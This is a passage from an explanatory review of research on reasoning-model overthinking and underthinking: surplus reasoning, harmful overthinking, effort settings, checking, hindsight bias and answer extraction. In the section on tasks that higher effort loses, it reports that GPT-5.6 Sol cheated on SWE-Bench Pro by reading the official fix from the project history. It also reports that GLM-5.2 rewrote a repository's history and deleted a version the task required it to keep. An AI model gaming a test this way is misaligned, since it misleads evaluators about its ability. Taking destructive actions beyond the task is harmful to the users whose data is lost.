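The overall averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

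| Task | Answer never changed, raw | Answer never changed, smoothed | Tokens after last change, raw | Tokens after last change, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 67.0% | 555 | 867 |
| Numerical questions | 19.4% | 23.5% | 847 | 1,193 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 148 | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 98.8% | 647 | 856 |

The headline figures of 32% and 760 tokens fit the smoothed results better than the raw ones. A simple average of the raw figures gives changes in about 43% of queries and about 550 tokens after the last change. Tool choice also lowers the overall rate of change considerably, because the model nearly always kept the tool it would have picked without reasoning. On numerical questions, the answer changed in about three quarters of cases even after smoothing. Reasoning usually did affect the answer to these questions, and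 the surplus reasoning came afterwards.

The token counts may understate the surplus. If the answer never changes, the whole trace comes after the model has settled on it. Yet for tool choice, where almost no answers changed, Datta and colleagues reported that only 41% of the raw reasoning tokens came after the last change. They seem to have averaged only over queries where the answer changed. Including the other queries would raise the share considerably.

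The pattern also appeared in a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wrote 70% of its reasoning tokens on numerical questions after the last lasting change. Higher effort also seems to add surplus. At medium effort, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b wrote 467 tokens after the last lasting change, or 28% of the trace. At high effort, it wrote 1,438, or 52%. On three much harder tests, including AIME 2026 and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, Datta and colleagues found that 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens came after the last change.

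However, if a model starts with a wrong answer and keeps it, this method counts the rest of the trace as surplus, although better reasoning might have corrected the mistake. *The termination circuit how reasoning models stop thinking*, a LessWrong forum post, avoids this problem with a stricter test, which finds the earliest point at which the forced answer is right and stays right for the rest of the trace. The median point was about 30% of the way through, so about 70% of a typical trace was surplus even by this standard.

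The post also describes checking whether the model could have answered without the reasoning. When the author paired each question with reasoning from a different problem, accuracy collapsed, which the author took as evidence that the right answers came from the model's own reasoning. But irrelevant reasoning may confuse a model, so forcing an answer with no reasoning, as Datta and colleagues did, is a cleaner comparison.

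### Simple tasks beyond mathematics

Most of these tests used mathematics, where answers are easy to mark. Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, tested 14 models on a wider range of simple tasks, including word problems, date arithmetic, logic puzzles, finding a fact in a long text, answering factual questions, and recognizing unanswerable questions. Some of the models can run with reasoning on or off, which allows a direct comparison of the two modes.

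Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning made models five to twenty times slower on simple tasks, with no substantial gain in accuracy. It barely helped on tasks that mainly required recalling or finding facts. On simple reasoning tasks, it mostly helped models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

They then varied the difficulty of the arithmetic and date questions. The results for Qwen3-235B, the largest model they tested, show both where reasoning is wasted and where it isn't:

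| Questions | Accuracy, reasoning off | Accuracy, reasoning on | Words, off | Words, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV, grade 1 | 97.4% | 100% | 47 | 320 |
| ASDIV, grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

With reasoning on, the model wrote several times as much on the easiest questions for a gain of two or three points. On GSM8K it gained almost 17 points, so even a very large model can benefit from reasoning about school mathematics. Zhang and colleagues still estimate that about 80% of the extra computation on GSM8K was wasted, because the model got most of those questions right with reasoning off. Saving that computation would require knowing in advance which questions the model could answer without reasoning.

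The harder date questions fit poorly with the view that most of the reasoning is surplus. At level 5, accuracy rose fivefold with reasoning on. Yet even there, some models reasoned for too long. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split traces into sub-thoughts, each containing an answer, and made the models reply after each one. On level 3 date questions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy climbed to 84.8% after eight sub-thoughts. A ninth raised it only to 85.1%, and the full traces scored 83.8%. After the eighth sub-thought, the model was mostly verifying an answer it already had.

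## The view that further reasoning spoils right answers

Some researchers think that excess reasoning causes errors as well as wasting compute. A model that already has the right answer may keep reasoning, find a bad reason to change it, and give a wrong one. If this happens often, stopping earlier could make models more accurate as well as save compute.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) tested 53 models on 14 kinds of basic mathematics task and found that reasoning models wrote about 18 times more tokens than other models, sometimes with lower accuracy. This hints that further reasoning can spoil right answers, but reasoning models differ from other models in more than the length of their output. To show that a model reached a right answer and then abandoned it, researchers have to follow the answer through a single trace.

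### Losing a right answer

Caldarella and colleagues did this in June 2026 by forcing early answers. A trace's first correct prefix is the shortest opening stretch from which the forced answer is right. Their harmful-overthinking rate, H, is the share of questions that have such a prefix but get a wrong final answer.

They compared each model's normal accuracy with its accuracy under ideal stopping, which ends every trace at its first correct prefix. Ideal stopping succeeds whenever any of the forced answers is right, so

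accuracy with ideal stopping − normal accuracy = H.

The gain from ideal stopping is therefore the same measurement as H. It can never be negative, and it depends on hindsight.

The main tests used five open models that read images as well as text: DualMind-VLM, MM-Eureka, ThinkLite-VL, VL-Rethinker and R1-VL. They answered questions from six benchmarks, three of which (MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision) test mathematics with pictures. These are the averages over the five models:

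| Benchmark | No reasoning | Normal length | Ideal stopping | Gain from ideal stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 81.9% | 82.6% | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| VMCBench | 75.7% | 76.5% | 84.5% | 8.0 |
| MMStar | 60.8% | 63.1% | 73.5% | 10.4 |
| MathVista | 65.3% | 70.6% | 81.3% | 10.7 |
| MathVerse | 37.1% | 50.3% | 63.0% | 12.7 |
| MathVision | 24.9% | 29.6% | 51.4% | 21.8 |

Caldarella and colleagues describe the average gain as nearly 10 points, but the 30 combinations of model and benchmark in their results average 11.6. They also give different maximum gains. The "up to 21%" in their abstract matches the average gain for MathVision in their summary chart. In the text, they cite 23.3 points for R1-VL on MathVision, but the largest gain among these models was 26.3 points, for ThinkLite-VL on the same benchmark (from 28.3% to 54.6%).

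H was more than twice as high on free-form questions as on multiple-choice ones, and it was higher still in tests without images. Qwen3 and InternS1 answered GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025:

| Model | Questions | No reasoning | Normal length | Ideal stopping | Steps, normal | Steps, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 | 28.9 |
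| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 | 29.9 |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 | 30.9 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 | 144.9 |

On AIME, both models lost a right answer on a third of the questions, but the samples may be very small. Qwen3's AIME percentages are all multiples of one twelfth and InternS1's are all multiples of one eighteenth, as they would be if they came from only 12 and 18 questions.

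H counts the right answers that further reasoning loses, but not the ones it gains. In the same tables, reasoning usually helped overall. With images, the models did better at their normal length than with no reasoning in 29 of the 30 combinations. The exception was ThinkLite-VL on VMCBench, which fell from 75.7% to 75.1%. Without images, reasoning raised accuracy by 19 to 33 points. So these models would generally do worse with no reasoning at all, even though they sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one as they continue.

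Caldarella and colleagues also found that, after the first right answer, the chance of staying right fell as the trace continued, levelling off at around 0.2 after about 100 more steps. This may not be steady decay, because only the longest traces have another 100 steps to measure. Those traces probably come from questions the model finds difficult, where its early right answers were already less secure.

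### What goes wrong in the extra steps

To find the causes, Caldarella and colleagues collected 4,842 harmful traces from the image tests. In each one they found the last point at which the forced answer was still right. They then gave another model, Qwen3.6-35B, the trace up to that point and the full trace, and asked it which kind of error the later steps had introduced:

- A visual error misreads or invents something in the picture. One model correctly counted six bricks missing from a wall, then decided that two were missing on the right side and changed its answer to five.
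- A calculation error is a mistake in arithmetic, algebra or the choice of formula.
- A logical error is any other faulty step. Asked which organism would decrease if gulls disappeared, a model first answered krill, which was right. It then explained that herring would increase, and answered herring.

Visual errors were the largest group in 15 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, logical errors were the largest in 14, and the two tied in one. Calculation errors were never the largest group and often made up less than 10% of cases. On MathVerse, logical errors made up about half or more of the cases for every model, and reached 70.9% for R1-VL.

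This suggests that the models mostly lost right answers by reinterpreting the question or contradicting themselves, so a calculator wouldn't have helped much. But the judge had to choose one of these three categories even in ambiguous cases, and none of them covers a lucky early guess that the model dropped after working through the problem.

### Tasks that higher effort loses

Comparing effort settings is another way to look for harm. If extra reasoning only ever helped, a model would solve at high effort every task it solved at low effort. Sun and colleagues tested this in October 2026 and found that it was often false.

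A rising total can hide the losses, as in this invented example:

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | solved | solved | solved | solved | failed | failed | failed | failed | 4 |
| High effort | solved | solved | solved | failed | solved | solved | solved | failed | 6 |

The total rises by two because the model gains three tasks and loses one. Someone who only needed task D would have been better off with low effort.

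Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in real results. When they raised the effort of the open model Inkling from low to medium on GPQA, it solved 16 more questions overall, but it failed all four attempts at five questions that it had solved at least once at low effort. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high effort to the next level up, it lost eight tasks and gained five, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

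Chance could explain much of this. Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a task, regardless of effort. If it tries once at each setting, it will succeed at low effort and fail at high effort a quarter of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's results changed on 13 tasks between the two settings. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would happen 58% of the time. More attempts don't remove the problem. If a model gets a question right one time in four, there is a 22% chance that it will succeed at least once in four tries at one setting and fail all four at the next.

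Sun and colleagues acknowledge this. They also looked at published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks that each model attempted four times at each setting. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher setting failed. Every model still lost at least one task at each increase in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 lost 12 and gained 7 when it went from high to the next level. But they conclude that such reversals happen about as often as expected by chance, and don't claim that higher effort made the model less likely to solve those tasks.

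The DeepSWE runs also allow a more direct test. Sun and colleagues estimated how often a model would succeed if it could retry once after a failure, for different combinations of low and high effort:

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 57.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | 76.8% | 79.9% |
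| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.5% | 61.5% |

If high effort regularly spoiled tasks that low effort could solve, starting with low effort should pick up those tasks and do better than two attempts at high effort, but two high-effort attempts did better for all five models. (For GLM-5.2, "low" means its high setting, the lowest at which it reasons.) High effort may still hurt on particular tasks, but on this test the tasks where it helped outweighed them. Starting low mainly saved money, cutting GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost from $6.04 to $3.80 per task.

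Average accuracy shows a similar pattern on AIME 2026, where each model tried every problem ten times. Seven of the eight models did best, or tied for best, at their highest effort setting. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7%. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which fell from 97.3% at high effort to 95.3% at max.

The results for agents are more mixed, and some apparent benefits of high effort come from cheating. The original test environment for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, contained the official fix in the project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at its highest setting. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model solved 59.1% of the tasks at both settings. This is a rough measurement because there were only 44 tasks, but it showed no sign that the extra effort helped.

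Some of the losses at high effort may be side effects of the test rules. Terminal-Bench limits the time for each task, so an agent that reasons for longer may not finish. SWE-Bench Pro runs counted as failures if they cost more than $5, even if the repair worked. In other cases, the extra work caused the failure. In one task about removing sensitive data from a code repository, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a version that the task required it to keep.

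### Why long traces are often wrong

Another common argument that further reasoning does harm is that long traces end in wrong answers more often than short ones. Researchers can sort a model's traces by length, divide them into ten equal groups and compare the groups' accuracy. If accuracy falls as length increases, the model may appear to have reasoned for too long.

Differences in difficulty can produce this result even if the extra reasoning does no harm. For example, a model might get 95% of 100 easy questions right and 40% of 100 hard ones, with trace length making no difference to accuracy within either group. If the model usually writes more on hard questions, the shorter half of the traces might cover 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and the longer half 20 easy and 80 hard. Accuracy would then be 84% in the shorter half and 51% in the longer half.

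A token cap, such as the one in Zhai and colleagues' redundancy tests, makes the drop in accuracy steeper, because a trace cut off before the answer counts as wrong. These unfinished traces all fall in the longest group, so accuracy there would be low even if all of them had been heading towards the right answer. With a higher cap, some would have reached it.

Comparing several attempts at the same question removes the differences in difficulty between questions. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this for individual problems in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*. They concluded that DeepSeek-R1 has a "sweet spot" for reasoning length, beyond which more reasoning can make it less accurate. They also found that it tends to keep returning to approaches it has already explored. Comparing attempts at the same question gives better evidence than comparing across questions, but the errors could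 still be causing the longer reasoning. If a model makes a mistake early on, its results may not fit together, and it may write more as it tries to work out why.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing the length themselves. They can vary the effort setting on the same questions, as Sun and colleagues did, with a cap high enough for the model to finish. They can also cut every trace at a point chosen without looking at the answer key, and compare the forced answers with the model's normal ones. In Zhang and colleagues' test on date questions, reasoning past the ninth sub-thought lowered Qwen3-32B's score by only about one point overall. This is far below most of the H values above, partly because the comparison also counts the answers that later reasoning corrected.

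### Tasks where more reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) deliberately built tasks on which models became less accurate overall as they reasoned for longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The tasks included simple counting questions with distracting details, predictions from data with misleading features, and logic puzzles with many constraints.

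Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant information as they reasoned. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but relied too heavily on familiar ways of framing a problem. In the prediction tasks, models started with sensible assumptions and moved towards features that had little to do with the result. These experiments are good evidence that more reasoning can make a model worse. But Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to bring out the problem, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.

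Newer models have shown similar declines on tasks that were not designed for this purpose. Sun and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2026 comparison of AI agents, in which higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs. Lin, Yang and colleagues (November 2026) found in *CaveBench* that effort had opposite effects on two models. Each question shows seven images from inside a simulated physical apparatus, such as a set of pendulums or a layered liquid. The model must work out which hidden controls someone operated at each of six steps, and an answer counts only if all six steps are right.

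Lin and colleagues ran both models at low and high effort on the same 200 questions. The medium-effort figures below come from their separate main comparison:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.5% | 68.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5% | 21.5% | 8.0% |

Gemini got 31 answers right at low effort and 16 at high effort, a drop that is probably too large to be chance. Sol improved overall. It went from 4 to 10 right answers out of 10 on driven pendulums, but from 7 to 5 on an apparatus where the model has to judge the load on a material from the patterns the material shows in polarized light. With ten questions per apparatus, that drop could easily be noise.

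Lin and colleagues suggest that more reasoning may draw a model's attention to more details in the images without helping it interpret them correctly. The token cap could instead explain Gemini's decline. In the effort experiment, Gemini could write at most 6,144 tokens before it had to answer, and Sol could write 8,192. If a model produced no usable answer, it got one more call at low effort, with up to 2,048 tokens. At high effort, Gemini may have run out of tokens more often and had to finish in this shorter call. If so, its score fell because the cap interrupted its reasoning, and it might have done better with more tokens.

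## The case for long reasoning

Long reasoning can be worthwhile even if much of it turns out to be unnecessary. Some problems take many steps, and a model that stops early will get them wrong. Checking every answer can also be useful even if it corrects only a few, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong.

*Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tests how a model's answers change when it must answer from only the first part of its reasoning trace. With the first 75% of the trace, the model kept more than 90% of its originally right answers. With half the trace, it kept about three quarters of them, and with a quarter, nearly half. Some wrong answers also became right.

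Most users would not accept losing a quarter of their right answers, even though the result could suggest waste, since half a trace is usually enough. The result is also much worse than one would expect from the redundancy figures of 61% to 93%, because Zhai and colleagues found the best place to cut each trace separately, whereas this test cut every trace at the same fraction. A uniform cut saves tokens on a trace that is almost all surplus but removes needed reasoning from a trace that has no surplus.

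### Problems that need many steps

A model could instead spend its tokens on many short attempts and take the most common answer, so the case for long reasoning depends partly on whether one long attempt can do something that many short ones can't.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, proved that for some problems about whether points in a network are connected, one long chain of thought has an exponential advantage over a vote among short ones. Intuitively, a model has to follow the links one after another, so an attempt that stops partway may do little better than a guess. Voting is a very inefficient way to improve on guesses. If each short attempt at a yes-or-no question is right 50.1% of the time, a majority vote needs about 250,000 attempts to be right 84% of the time.

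*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar pattern in long, step-by-step tasks. At each turn, the researchers sampled several answers from Gemma3 12B without reasoning and took a majority vote, using about as many tokens as reasoning would have used. The vote helped slightly, but reasoning helped much more.

On mathematics problems, several short attempts do better than one extended attempt. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared two ways of spending a fixed number of tokens on three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One extended a single trace by prompting the model to wait and think more, and the other ran several traces in parallel. With 16,000 tokens, the parallel traces were around 22% more accurate. This is a good reason not to push a model past its natural stopping point, but it is weaker evidence about the traces that models write without such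 prompting.

### Checking as insurance

Defenders of long reasoning think checking can be worthwhile even if it usually finds no error, just as insuring a house can be sensible even though most people never make a claim.

In the "2 plus 3" study, Chen and colleagues found that when an output contained a right answer, the first solution had it more than 92% of the time. The remaining right answers, up to 8%, first appeared in a later solution. QwQ answered 93% of the MATH-500 problems correctly. If 8% of those right answers depended on a later solution, stopping after the first would lower its accuracy to about 86% and double its wrong answers from 7 to 14 in 100.

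That is the largest benefit the 92% figure allows, and the true benefit could be much smaller. The figure also leaves out correct answers that later reasoning made wrong. *REIN* (2026) describes a method for training models to reflect on a draft answer and to abstain when it is unreliable. In its results, reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 correct drafts wrong (0.9%), for a net gain of 60 correct answers out of 3,201 (1.9%).

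With rates like these, checking only improves accuracy if enough of the drafts are wrong. Let w be the share of drafts that are wrong, r the share of wrong drafts that checking repairs, and s the share of right drafts that it spoils. Checking repairs rw of all answers and spoils s(1 − w), so it raises accuracy when

w > s / (r + s).

With the figures above, the threshold is about 7.5%. If the rates stayed the same, checking would lower accuracy on any set of questions where more than 92.5% of the drafts were already right. The rates probably change with difficulty, but the example shows how checking could help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones.

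The benefits of checking also depend on the model. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that QwQ's checks fixed none of its wrong answers and made three right ones wrong, mostly because they repeated the earlier reasoning. Kang and colleagues found a modest benefit across a wider range of models, where everything after the first proposed answer added 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Whether a gain of that size is worth paying for depends on how serious a mistake would be. If checking costs one cent per question and corrects two answers in 100, each correction costs 50 cents. That would be expensive for a trivia quiz and very cheap for a drug dose calculation.

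### Underthinking

In January 2025, a month after the "2 plus 3" paper, some of the same researchers described an opposite fault in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They called it underthinking, meaning that a model drops a promising approach before working it through.

On AIME 2024, reasoning models used on average 225% more tokens in wrong responses than in right ones, and switched approach far more often. In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 approaches in 7,681 tokens and ended with a guess, although its first approach, which took up 411 tokens, could have led to the right answer.

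Wang and colleagues measured this with an underthinking score. For N wrong responses,

underthinking score = (1/N) × Σ (1 − Fᵢ/Tᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in response i and Fᵢ is the number up to the end of the first approach that could have led to the right answer. If there is no such approach, Fᵢ equals Tᵢ and the response adds nothing to the score. The example scores 1 − 411/7,681, or 94.6%. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024 and 65.4% on the hardest level of MATH-500.

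A trace like this could easily count as overthinking too, since most of it comes after the useful part. Someone who saw it that way would end the trace sooner, while Wang and colleagues wanted the model to stay with its first approach for longer.

They also report that more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one promising approach, but this is weak evidence. They gave two other models the right answer and had them judge each approach. In a test of this method, about 18% of bad approaches passed. If such errors were independent, a response with six approaches, all bad, would have a 70% chance of containing at least one that passed.

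Better evidence comes from an experiment in which they discouraged switching. For the first 600 tokens of each approach, they subtracted 3 from the model's internal score for words such as "alternatively", which cuts the odds of writing them about twentyfold. Each model attempted every question 32 times:

| Model | Questions | Normal accuracy | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500, level 5 | 83.1% | 83.7% |
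| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% |

Accuracy rose every time, but usually only slightly. The penalty cut DeepSeek-R1's switching words from 13.8 to 5.7 per response but raised its accuracy by only one point, so switching was probably not its main problem.

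Another result from the same study favours short traces. When Wang and colleagues sampled four R1 attempts at each AIME question and kept the shortest, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 81.4%, compared with 79.3% for a majority vote. A model may need to develop an approach fully, but the attempt that does so needn't be the longest.

Underthinking is still a complaint. *WordPolo* (2026), which tests whether models can guess a hidden word from feedback about meaning, lists both overthinking and underthinking among the failures of reasoning models.

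### Scoring both mistakes together

Because a test of easy questions will favour models that reason little and a test of hard ones will favour models that reason a lot, *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. The easy part has 1,327 general questions, such as how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres, and 133 simple mathematics problems. The hard part has 550 puzzles of 11 kinds and 60 competition problems.

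On the easy half, a right answer reached with h reasoning tokens scores 1 − h/1,000, or zero if h is above 1,000. On the hard half, only accuracy counts. The combined score is

2 × easy score × hard accuracy / (easy score + hard accuracy),

which tends to be close to the lower of the two. A model can't make up for failing one half by doing very well on the other. These are some of the results from the 33 models tested:

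| Model | Reasoning | Easy accuracy | Reasoning tokens on easy half | Easy score | Hard accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | off | 96.9% | 0 | 96.7 | 18.9% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | on | 98.3% | 1,632 | 14.6 | 55.5% | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 97.4% | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1% | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 99.3% | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3% | 64.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | on | 97.1% | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9% | 68.3 |
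| o3 | on | 97.5% | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0% | 71.1 |

For Qwen3 and Sonnet, reasoning added one or two points on the easy half and 26 to 37 points on the hard half. OpenAI's o3 had the best combined score.

Aggarwal and colleagues chose the questions in a way that exaggerates this contrast. They kept a general question only if Llama-4-Maverick answered it correctly all eight times, which leaves little room for reasoning to help. They kept a hard task only if the small Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning beat Qwen3-235B without it by more than ten points, so the selection itself accounts for part of Qwen3-235B's large gain. Sonnet wasn't used in the selection, so its 26-point gain is better evidence. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often users ask either kind of question.

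Training a model to reason less can make it less accurate on hard questions. Aggarwal and colleagues tested six combinations of a model and a shortening method, and accuracy on hard questions fell in five of them. In the worst case, a training method called L1 cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning on easy questions by 45% but lowered its accuracy on hard ones from 47.7% to 34.6%. The exception was AdaptThink applied to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which cut reasoning on easy questions by 82% and raised accuracy on hard ones by 1.8 points.

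### More effort in an unfamiliar environment

Agents can benefit from more reasoning too. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names such as "fn_3d8a" and no descriptions. The agents had to learn what the tools did by trial and error and use them to complete five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions per task. In a harder version, seven of the tools swapped names after every task.

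Each agent played 20 episodes per setting. These are the shares in which it completed all five tasks:

| Model | Fixed names, low effort | Fixed names, high effort | Changing names, low effort | Changing names, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

Gemini's rise from 2 episodes to 18 is far too large to be chance. Low effort didn't save tokens per solved task. With changing names, Gemini used between 3,332 and 3,382 tokens per solved task at every effort level. Sonnet used 13,274 at low effort and 11,652 at high. Toh and colleagues describe the extra effort as much more expensive, which fits the roughly fourfold rise in Gemini's total tokens, but Gemini also solved about four times as many tasks.

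More reasoning did not lead the agents to a better search strategy, although a simple one existed. Suppose P reads files, Q lists them and R tests a connection, and then the names change places. An agent that wants to read a file calls P and finds that it now tests the connection. R used to do that, so the agent calls R and finds that it now lists files. Q used to do that, so the agent calls Q, which now reads the file. With seven names changing places, this method needs at most six extra calls, provided that the agent's record of the old names is complete. The expected number is 4.25 extra calls per task.

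Sonnet took 8.9 times that many extra actions at low effort and 7.5 times that many at high effort. When it could follow the chain, it called the right tool within three actions about 14% of the time at both levels, compared with 10.6% for random choice. Higher effort seems to have helped by reducing more basic mistakes. At low effort, Gemini quit early in every episode it failed, while Sonnet kept trying tools it had already explored and ran out of actions. Both problems became much rarer at high effort.

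### The objection from hindsight

The evidence that models reason for too long often depends on the answer key, which a model doesn't have when it decides whether to stop. Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, nobody could use their ideal stopping rule in practice.

The answer key can also make luck look like knowledge. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options and makes ten independent guesses. The chance that at least one is right is

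1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94%.

The model's last guess counts as its final answer and is right only 25% of the time. Ideal stopping would therefore appear to raise accuracy from 25% to 94%, and the harmful-overthinking rate would be 69%, even though the model never knew any of the answers.

In real traces the effect is smaller, because each forced answer usually matches the one before. Suppose the model keeps its previous guess nine times out of ten and guesses again otherwise. If it hasn't been right yet, each new step has a 2.5% chance of producing a right answer. The chance of at least one right answer in ten is then

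1 − 0.75 × 0.975⁹ = 40%,

and the apparent gain from ideal stopping falls from 69 points to 15. But longer traces provide more chances. On GPQA, Qwen3's traces averaged about 125 steps. A model guessing in this way would be right at least once in a trace of that length 97% of the time.

Qwen3's real accuracy on GPQA was 56% at normal length and 78% with ideal stopping, so it was not guessing like this throughout. Luck could still explain part of the 22-point difference. Researchers could estimate how much by picking one wrong option for each question in advance and counting how often the forced answers match it before the model settles on a different answer.

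Caldarella and colleagues reply by comparing answer formats. If harmful overthinking came from lucky guesses, it should be at least as common in multiple-choice questions, where guesses are more often right. Instead, it was less common. Among questions with at least one right forced answer, the final answer was wrong in 11% of multiple-choice cases and 24% of free-form ones. Their tests without images showed the same pattern.

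This answers the simplest version of the objection. A random guess at a free-form number is almost never right, so guessing among four options can't explain the higher free-form rate. However, a model may be alternating between two plausible candidates, like the 95 and 135 in the train example. If one is right, the model is more likely to pick it by chance than it would be with four options. The free-form questions may also have been harder, which could explain the difference. A fairer comparison would use the same questions with and without options.

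The reply also does not solve the practical problem. Even if every early right answer reflected real knowledge, the model would still need a way to identify which early answers were right.

### The limits of forced early answers

If a model keeps reasoning after its trace is cut, the forced answer may depend on the later reasoning instead of the reasoning before the cut.

The papers' appendices show how well each study kept the model from reasoning further during the forced answer. Zhai and colleagues allowed 64 tokens for that answer. Their prompt opened an answer box, and they read only the text before it closed, so the model had almost no room to reason. Caldarella and colleagues also opened a box, but their appendix gives no token limit. A separate model then extracted the answer from the output, so the tested model could have filled in the box, reasoned further and changed its answer.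 The open box makes this unlikely, but a token limit would have been safer.

Caldarella and colleagues repeated their analysis of one model, VL-Rethinker, on MathVision with different random seeds, prompts and extractors. The questions stayed in much the same order when ranked by the number of steps needed for a right answer. Changing the prompt affected the order most.

Working in the response is a bigger problem for comparisons between reasoning on and reasoning off. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compares the two at similar total lengths. The researchers first let the model answer without a trace and with no explicit limit on response length, then gave the reasoning version a slightly smaller token budget. The version without a trace could still work through the problem in its response. On the hard half of OptimalThinkingBench, Qwen3-235B wrote 1,501 tokens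 on average with reasoning off. Good results in this mode show that a model can do without a separate trace, but it may still need to write out its working in the response.

Another limit of the redundancy figures is that Zhai and colleagues excluded every trace that ended in a wrong answer. For R1-Distill-7B on MATH-500, they excluded 189 of the 450 traces. Those traces probably came more often from difficult problems, where the model may have needed more reasoning than it produced. Since redundancy fell as problems got harder, a typical trace may be less redundant than a typical successful one.

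How far a trace can be shortened also depends on which model reads it. Zhai and colleagues compared each model with their outside decoder, GPT-4o mini, on individual MATH-500 traces. DeepSeek-R1 needed about as much text as GPT-4o mini to find the answer, averaging two more steps. Qwen3 needed 28 fewer steps than GPT-4o mini, although this comparison covered only 48 of its traces. R1's early steps therefore seem to contain enough for another model to find the answer, while Qwen3's often don't.

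A model's forced answer can also underestimate what its partial trace contains, since an outside reader sometimes gets a better answer from the same trace. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports results for seven reasoning models cut off after 1,500 tokens on five benchmarks, where the tasks involve choosing among known options. When the models had to answer from their own unfinished traces, they were right 71.7% of the time. When a separate decision model called Jev read the traces and chose the answer, accuracy was 75.8%.

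## The view that the answer is there but misread

Some errors researchers attribute to models are errors in reading their outputs. A benchmark may have thousands of questions, so a program usually looks for the final answer in each output and compares it with the answer key. If the program picks out the wrong text or finds nothing, it marks a right answer as wrong. On this view, researchers should check how they read the outputs before they blame the reasoning.

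Verma shows how much this can matter. Qwen3-8B answered 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K once, and Verma scored the same saved outputs with three extraction rules:

| Rule | Marked right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the output | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after a "####" marker | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign; otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

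The outputs were identical, so the gap of nearly 36 points comes entirely from the rules. The longest rule did worst because its patterns sometimes matched an intermediate calculation.

### How extraction rules work

Common extraction rules look for one of these:

- an answer cue, such as "the answer is" or "Answer:", followed by the answer
- a box, which is a typesetting command that many models put around a final answer in mathematics
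- an option letter, such as (B)
- the last number or capital letter in the output

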